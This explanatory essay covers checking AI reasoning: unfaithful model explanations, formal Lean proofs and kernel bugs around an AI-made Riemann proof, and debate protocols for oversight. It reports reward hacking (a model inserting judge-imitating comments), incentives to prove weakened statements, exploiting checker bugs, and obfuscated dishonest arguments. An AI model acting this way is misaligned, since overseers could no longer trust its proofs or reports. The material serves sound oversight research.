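Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in their review *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware that something influenced them, and when they explain a response, they tend to name whatever seems a plausible cause. For example, a shopper might pick a jar because it stood at eye level and sincerely say it looked like the best one. The model that described carrying the 1 did something similar when it gave the usual explanation for a correct sum.

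Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, describes a polarised debate among psychologists over verbal reports, with Nisbett and Wilson on one side and Ericsson and Simon, who defended some uses of these reports, on the other. Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say while working on a problem more than what they say about it later. The same distinction may apply to language models, which can use a chain of thought to reach an answer but cannot use an explanation they write afterwards.

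Even if people's explanations are often unfaithful, Barez and colleagues argue that there are reasons to expect more of a model's. In important matters, they say, people's accounts face other checks, such as official documents, while users often accept a chain of thought without any. They add that researchers may examine the inside of a model without the consent they would need to examine a person. The comparison with people suggests checking a model's explanations against other evidence, as a court checks a witness's testimony, though it does not make those explanations any more accurate.

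### When a mismatch matters

The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 misdescribes what it did, but the arithmetic in it is correct. Anyone who adds 6 and 9, carries the 1 and adds the tens will get 95 and know that the sum is right. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone found a conclusion (the context of discovery) from what justifies it (the context of justification). A complete proof includes all its justification, though its author may have found it in a dream. Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check.

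A judgement is harder to check when the text leaves out part of the reasoning behind it. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and cites the applicant's short employment history. The bank can confirm that the history is short, but it cannot tell from the text whether this should outweigh the applicant's savings, or whether the model actually based its advice on the applicant's postcode. If it did, the bank could check every stated reason and still miss the one that determined the advice.

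Many medical explanations fall between these two cases. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. This is true if the findings in the explanation are enough to support the diagnosis on their own. If the doctor finds them only suggestive but accepts the diagnosis because the model's answer sounds confident, the doctor is relying on how the model weighed the evidence, which nobody has checked.

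Tracing can sometimes provide part of that check. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. The stated reason had therefore affected the answer. In a case of possible heart disease, the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses.

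A mismatch also matters to anyone who uses an explanation to predict what a system will do. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a person who believed the model's account of its sum might expect it to add twenty-digit numbers just as reliably. The method it actually used may not be as reliable for numbers that long. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, mistakes the cyclist for a road sign and reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the report would look for a fault in how the car detects objects, when the fault was in how it classifies them.

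Researchers often treat a chain of thought as a true account of how a model reasoned. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that worked with chains of thought. The main claims of 217 papers, including 14 of the 35 on medicine, depended on this assumption.

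## Can a formal proof stand in for a human reader?

A proof does not have to describe how its author found it, so a checker can ignore what an AI system writes about its own reasoning and test the proof alone. Testing a proof usually takes a human reader, but AI systems now write proofs that are far too long to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's language model. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. Nobody read it all, but experts certified it as correct a day later because computers had checked every step.

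### How a proof assistant works

Alpöge's proof is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in principle do this by hand, but there are so many steps that they use a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A very short theorem in Lean looks like this:

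```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line formally states that, for any statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair, a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. The second line, the proof of the theorem, is a rule that takes any such pair, h, and returns its parts in the opposite order.

The kernel, the small program that makes the final decision, then checks the second line. Since h proves "P and Q", its second part, h.2, proves Q and its first part, h.1, proves P. The new pair therefore proves "Q and P", as the first line requires, and the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the pair would have proved "P and Q", and Lean would have rejected it.

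Logicians call this kind of system a type theory, because every object has a type and a statement is the type of its proofs. Bertrand Russell introduced type theory in 1903 to deal with a paradox he had found in the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Type theory gives no way to write down such a set. Most mathematicians learn set theory instead, which avoids the paradox through its choice of axioms. Hales reassures them with a 1997 result by Werner, who showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's and, with extra axioms about very large sets, back again.

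People writing longer proofs use programs called tactics to fill in routine steps, or let an AI system write the whole proof. A tactic or an AI system may make many mistakes, but these should not matter, because Lean turns the output into explicit steps and the kernel checks each one. Most proofs also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, so an author who needs a well-known inequality can cite it instead of proving it again.

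A proof may also rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three are standard:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound`: if one groups objects that count as equivalent, equivalent objects end up in the same group, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number.

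An author who has not finished a proof in Lean can write `sorry` in place of the missing part and carry on. Lean then adds another axiom to the list of axioms the proof depends on, so anyone who prints that list can see that the proof is incomplete.

### Four checks in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ. For any number s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i is the square root of −1 and x is the "real part". The function is zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

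Alpöge released the proof without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, which contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Volunteers are now asking all four about Alpöge's files.

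They first asked whether the formal statement was the right one. It says that every complex number s for which ζ(s) = 0, apart from 1 and the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. Alpöge had taken it from Mathlib, along with the definition of ζ that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over the statement carefully.

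The second question was whether the code compiled, that is, whether Lean could turn all of it into explicit steps without errors. This takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 of Alpöge's files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Dozens of other people compiled them and got the same exported proof.

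Third, the volunteers had to make sure that the theorem in the files was the one they had read. Lean code can contain programs that run during compilation, and such a program could change how Lean interprets a statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore advises users to treat any unreviewed AI-written proof as if its author were trying to cheat. It recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate "challenge" file that depends only on Mathlib, and the tool compares it with the theorem that the files prove. Checks with comparator and a second, independent tool both showed that the two matched. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical, so nobody had altered the definition of ζ.

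The last question was whether the proof was valid. The volunteers exported it as plain data, with no programs in it that could interfere, and gave it to several kernels. The export takes up about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland's page lists these results from the first day:

| Kernel | Written by | What it accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | Lean's developers | All 175,187 files, one by one | Done by about 18:17 UTC |
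| nanoda | Chris Bailey | The whole export | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | The whole export (1,468,418 declarations) | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | All 175,187 files, one by one | Done by about 21:55 UTC |

Five files exceeded lean4lean's normal limit on the number of steps but passed when Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it could not handle one kind of definition in it. No kernel rejected anything, and the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms.

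On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It listed Lean's own kernel among those that had checked the export, although Maier reports that the kernel was still checking it on the morning of 22 November. This discrepancy mattered less after 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that comparator took five hours to check this version and that all six kernels it used accepted the proof.

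### What a formal statement can hide

A kernel does not fill in missing steps as a sympathetic reader would, so none of the gaps that referees let pass in ordinary proofs can survive in a formal one. Unstated assumptions can still get in through the statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. Many people start the natural numbers at 1 and would see nothing wrong. In Lean they start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile.

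An author who made this mistake would discover it when trying to prove the theorem. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author excluded zero but also added the condition that c is smaller than a. Then a^n is always larger than c^n, so the two sides can never be equal. A proof would take a few lines, and every kernel would rightly accept it, but it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If developers reward an AI system whenever a kernel accepts its proof, the system has a strong incentive to find statements like this.

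The condition that s is not 1 in the formal Riemann hypothesis also comes from how Lean works. At 1, the sum that defines ζ grows without limit, so mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined. In Lean, however, every function has a value everywhere, and even 1/0 equals 0. Mathlib's ζ(1) is therefore about −0.977, a number with no mathematical significance. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that goes through the statement clause by clause, recounts that Loeffler's first version left out the condition and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg spotted the problem. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have been a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value is not 0, the condition turned out to make no difference.

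Alpöge's files also prove the matching result for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that help count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He had to write the statements for these himself. One covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it also allowed a real part of 0, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros there. A person has about twenty lines to read, including the five theorems and the list of axioms.

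Even those lines depend on the definitions behind them. The shorter proof uses the same words as the original but a different version of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that the main definitions matched but some lower-level ones did not, and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent.

The statements of some theorems take far more reading. The classification theorem lists the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the theorem in 2026. Its statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. The definitions include those of the sporadic groups, a small number of exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thought the best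 evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups would be good evidence against some errors in its definitions but not others. If a definition described the wrong group, a real simple group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on it.

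### When the code and the paper differ

Sometimes the formal statement is fine but does not match what the author has told people. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced in an average of three hours each. According to Buzzard, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have thought it did.

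Careful authors also overstate what their formal proofs show. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

A formal proof may also leave the written proof unchecked, even when both reach the same conclusion. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have solutions that break down in finite time. It published two proofs, one in ordinary mathematical prose and one in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not follow the prose one. An AI system that translates a proof succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty argument as it translates.

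They also prove that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than problems that computers are known to be unable to solve. This result applies to the worst possible texts, and an expert can still compare a particular proof with its translation. The mismatch does not put the theorem in doubt, because the Lean proof supports it, just as Euler's proof supports the claim that there is no largest prime. But the Lean proof does not show that a different argument for the same conclusion is valid. Anyone who later explains Alpöge's proof in prose will have to show separately that the explanation is correct.

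### Who checks the checker?

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with help from AI. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

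*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how this happened. Lean users can define new kinds of objects in terms of existing ones. For some complicated definitions, the kernel discarded part of the definition before checking it, and Kumar's proof contained an invalid expression in that part. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can accept a proof of any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

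Nanoda checked the part that the kernel had discarded, but an unrelated bug of its own led it to accept the invalid expression. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers were not worth the trouble. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared them to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only for it to break down along with the first. He preferred a design from the 1970s, in which the programming language lets users create theorems only through the rules of inference and nobody has to store the proofs for a second check. He acknowledged that such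 systems have also had bugs.

Two days later, de Moura reported evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These mistakes do not quite meet Paulson's challenge, because they came from a deliberate search and nobody had published a false theorem with them, but they do show that two separately written programs tend to fail in different places. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) fixed the mistakes that August, and its notes in the Lean Language Reference describe two bugs that could have misled even comparator users who did not also run another checker such as nanoda.

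### A kernel with a proof of its own

Adding more checkers makes it less likely that they all share a mistake, but cannot rule it out. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) decided that the real remedy was a checker with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem, and he began working on one with Claude. The first version had to justify each step as it ran and was too slow to be useful. The next version, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it could accept. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that Claude programmed con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision.

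The proof interprets Lean's type theory in set theory:

1. Every type stands for a set, and every object of that type stands for a member of the set.
2. A statement is the type of its own proofs, so a proof of the statement stands for a member of the statement's set.
3. False stands for the empty set, which has no members.
4. If everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation, it can never accept a proof of False.

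Claude had to prove the "if" in the last step, that everything con-leche accepts fits. Such a proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic itself might contain a contradiction, which careful programming could not remove.

Two doubts remain about con-leche's proof. It is written in Lean and was checked by Lean's own kernel, the program with the history of bugs. It also assumes that set theory is consistent. It has to assume something of this kind because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Separately, the compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A bug in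 Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so running both programs gives some protection against bugs in either compiler.

### Where the supports end

For the Riemann proof to be wrong, several things would have to go wrong together, even though it may look circular to check a proof about con-leche with Lean's kernel and then use con-leche to confirm what the kernel has accepted. Lean's kernel would have to accept both a false proof of the hypothesis and a false proof about con-leche. Con-leche would need a flaw that this particular 17-million-line proof happened to trigger. Nanoda, which Bailey wrote without relying on either, would need a matching flaw.

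Suppose two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. That calculation works for accidental errors, but Kumar's disproof shows how it can fail, because its invalid expression fitted the bugs in both programs. Someone who wants to fool two checkers can look for a proof that exploits bugs in both. Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

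The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. Lean4lean copied the official kernel's treatment of new definitions and had the same bug. Con-ron follows con-leche step by step. The same AI model, Claude, helped write the Riemann proof, wrote con-leche, and carried out the checks that Sutherland and Rubinstein ran. This raises the risk of a shared mistake, so it matters that people wrote nanoda and Lean's own kernel, and that the proof about con-leche had to pass a kernel that Claude did not write.

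The chain ends in assumptions that no checker can test. One is that set theory is consistent, but nearly all of modern mathematics already relies on this, so a mathematician who accepts ordinary theorems takes on little extra risk by assuming it here. Another is that the compiler and processor work correctly, and people can reduce the risk of a fault by repeating the check on different machines. Sutherland has published the exported proof with instructions, and anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can run con-leche on it in a few minutes.

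Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority, and that he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. This seems right about most believers. Few mathematicians have read a kernel's code, so they rely on people like Breitner who have, much as most believers in the four colour theorem rely on those who understood Appel and Haken's program. But on Duede and Davey's account, someone who understands how a kernel works can know the theorem without reading its proof. The authority is also unusually easy to test, because a sceptic can write a new kernel. A public collection of Lean checkers had 36 entries by December 2026.

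### What is left for human readers

A formal proof can replace the part of a referee's work that people do worst, which is checking every step of a long argument. A proof checker would have rejected Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem. Someone still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it matches the intended theorem, and for a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, that may take an expert months.

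The value of a machine check depends on what people already knew. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues contrast two cases in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of it in 11 days, and Avigad and his colleagues expect that code to have little lasting value. Buzzard praised the achievement and went on with his own formal proof, which follows a more modern route. The check mattered much more for Navier–Stokes, because most of OpenAI's prose proof was incomprehensible and the Lean proof was mathematicians' main reason to believe the result. The Riemann hypothesis was an even clearer case, because there was no prose proof to read.

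Avigad and colleagues value formal proofs mostly for what people can do with them afterwards, such as finding a more general theorem or a better definition. A kernel doesn't help with this, because it checks a routine lemma in the same way as the central idea of a proof. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on that project tried to tidy up the code. They found it easier to throw it away and write their own, still with a lot of help from AI. Alpöge wrote in the note he released with the Riemann proof that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

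## Can a weaker checker test a stronger reasoner by questioning it?

A checker can test some claims by asking a much more capable reasoner a few well-chosen questions. This takes far less work than going through every step of a formal proof, as a kernel must, and most reasoners do not supply a formal proof. For exact claims about numbers or graphs, these methods have mathematical guarantees. Researchers have been trying since 2018 to get similar guarantees for arguments in ordinary language.

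### Checking a product without doing the multiplication

A certificate is something that someone provides with a claim to make the claim easy to check. For example, 89 and 97 are a certificate that 8,633 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them and get 8,633. The list of 512 points in the cap set was also a certificate.

A checker can sometimes test an answer without repeating the work that produced it. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, and reports that the product is C. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that takes far fewer. The checker tosses coins to make a list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two lists match.

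For example, let A be (1 2; 3 4) and B be (2 0; 1 3), with semicolons separating the rows. Their product is (4 6; 10 12), but the program reports C, which has 13 instead of 12. If r is (0, 1), then B times r is (0, 3) and A times (B times r) is (6, 12), while C times r is (6, 13), so the checker catches the error. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10) and the checker misses the error. The wrong number is in the second column, so the checker catches it whenever the second entry of r is 1, which is half the time.

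Larger tables may contain many errors that partly cancel out, but a wrong product still passes each round with probability at most one half. If one entry of the product is wrong and all of r is fixed except the entry for that column, switching that entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two final lists, so at most one of the two values can make the gap disappear. After 20 rounds, each with a new r, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. Each round multiplies a table by a list three times, at a million multiplications each, so 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

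The checker doesn't need to know how the program found C. But the checker must toss the coins after the program has committed to its answer. If the program had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass.

### Questions that the prover cannot foresee

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. A standard example asks whether two graphs are really different or are the same graph with its dots renamed. If they are the same, the prover can show it with a certificate that lists which dot in one graph matches which dot in the other. If they are different, the checker could try every possible matching, but two graphs with 30 dots each already have more than 10^32 of them. The checker can do this instead:

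1. Secretly toss a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Rename its dots at random and show the prover the result.
3. Ask which of the two graphs it came from.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was renamed. If they are the same, the renamed graph could have come from either, and even an unlimited prover can only guess. A prover that lied about the graphs being different would therefore have less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers give the checker excellent evidence that the graphs differ, without revealing how the prover can tell.

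Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Karloff, Fortnow and Nisan, proved that a fast checker can use this kind of questioning to verify the answers to exactly those yes-or-no questions that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. Here, the checker's time and the computer's memory can each grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One question that can be checked this way is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

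The proof turns the question into a calculation with polynomials, which are expressions such as x² and 3x − 2. These two are equal only when x is 1 or 2. Suppose the right answer is one of them and the prover commits to the other. If the checker then picks x at random from a million whole numbers, the chance of missing the error is at most two in a million. Each round reduces the claim to a simpler one until the checker can do the last calculation alone.

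This only works if the checker can write the claim as an exact formula. Nobody knows how to do that for "this policy will reduce poverty" or "this patient should have surgery".

### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using an opponent instead of random questions. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them said the most true and useful things. During training, each system is rewarded for winning. For example, one system, Alice, recommends Alaska for a holiday, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument that the debaters chose as most likely to win, rather than everything about Alaska and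 Bali.

The proposal depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with counting primes. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count. Alice has to divide those three between 9–12 and 13–16, and claims two and one. Bob disputes the count for 9–12. Alice claims one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12, Bob disputes the count for 9–10, and Alice has to say that 9 is prime. The judge can see that 9 is 3 × 3. Each step halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 steps, and the judge would have to do little more than check that Alice's counts add up and test whether one number is prime.

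Irving and colleagues proved that debates can settle all the questions in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge needs to look at very little of the transcript. In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents argue about pictures of handwritten digits by revealing single pixels to a program that could see only six. The debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

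### Flaws that nobody can find

Unlike Bob in the prime-number example, real debaters often can't tell which part of an argument contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano reported this in *Debate update* in 2020 after trying debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

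Their example is RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Fast tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. An honest opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot tell which. If the opponent could always tell, repeating the argument with new values of X would soon reveal a factor.

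A judge might learn to distrust this argument, since factoring is well known to be hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Whether the argument is honest or not, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks it is probably sound, and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the debaters never disagreed about any step by more than 100% against 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

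If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find the flaw only 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if it is short enough to search or would take many separate flaws to make it wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem differently, proving that an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so they can no longer go straight to the disputed part.

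### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, scoring points if she is right. They repeat the process with that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

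Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each step a 10% chance of being the false one. Whichever step Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again among ten smaller steps, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument because she cannot find the flaw either.

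The protocol has a price for honest provers, since Bob can also put low probabilities on the steps of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice still wins under two conditions:

- Alice can answer every smaller question that comes up.
- The argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make only a small difference to the conclusion.

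If either condition fails, Alice may lose even when her claim is true. But Bob can still keep a dishonest Alice's average score low, using only moderately more computing power than Alice. This guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the result on any one question may still be wrong. Alice must also divide each claim into only a few parts, because each extra part multiplies the estimate of Bob's work by about eight. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

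An ordinary mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, because one false step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate the rest.

### How many pieces of evidence a lie needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that shows why stability matters. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support a method, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had listed only 50, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all. In the new protocol, Bob can point out that the claim depends too delicately on its parts,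 and Alice loses immediately.

Each paper may in turn depend on further evidence. With three such levels, all as stable as the first, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 300 debates would catch it with 99% probability. Checking everything would mean looking at 99 × 99 × 99 items, almost a million. Unlike the prover-estimator protocol, this one works for each question and not just on average, and Bob's method works whatever Alice does.

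Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask a human judge questions. Shamir's theorem gets around this limit because the checker can turn the claim into polynomials. They write that one would more or less have to "read the code" behind human judgement to do the same with it. They think this is implausible, though other ways around the limit may exist.

### Debates with human and AI judges

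These theorems assume that the judge gets the last, simple question right. Experiments test whether real judges do. In early experiments, the debaters could often see a text the judge could not, and debate helped, partly because the debaters could quote from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the benefits were smaller when the judge could see everything.

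Elasky and colleagues tested this harder version with programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with a setup in which only the proposer argued. Adding the critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges in those pairs also checked the answers much less themselves when they had a critic to read, and treated the critic's view as a report to summarise. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

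The largest recent experiment with people gave better results for human judges than for AI ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments, so guessing would give 50%:

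| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The people who read a debate improved significantly, but they started below chance and ended only modestly above it. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be random variation, but Gemma's is too large for that. AI judges sometimes do better than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges instructed to take on human personas were right 78.5% of the time.

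### When systems train to win

The debaters in these experiments had not trained against their judges. Such training could make them more truthful or better at fooling the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists have focused too much on which answers a debate can certify and too little on what a model would learn from it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as the reward. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. When the model trained without an opponent, the judge's verdicts became increasingly favorable, but the answers eventually got worse. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about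 90% of its solutions.

They then trained the same model to also play a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge maintained roughly its earlier accuracy for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak instead of falling.

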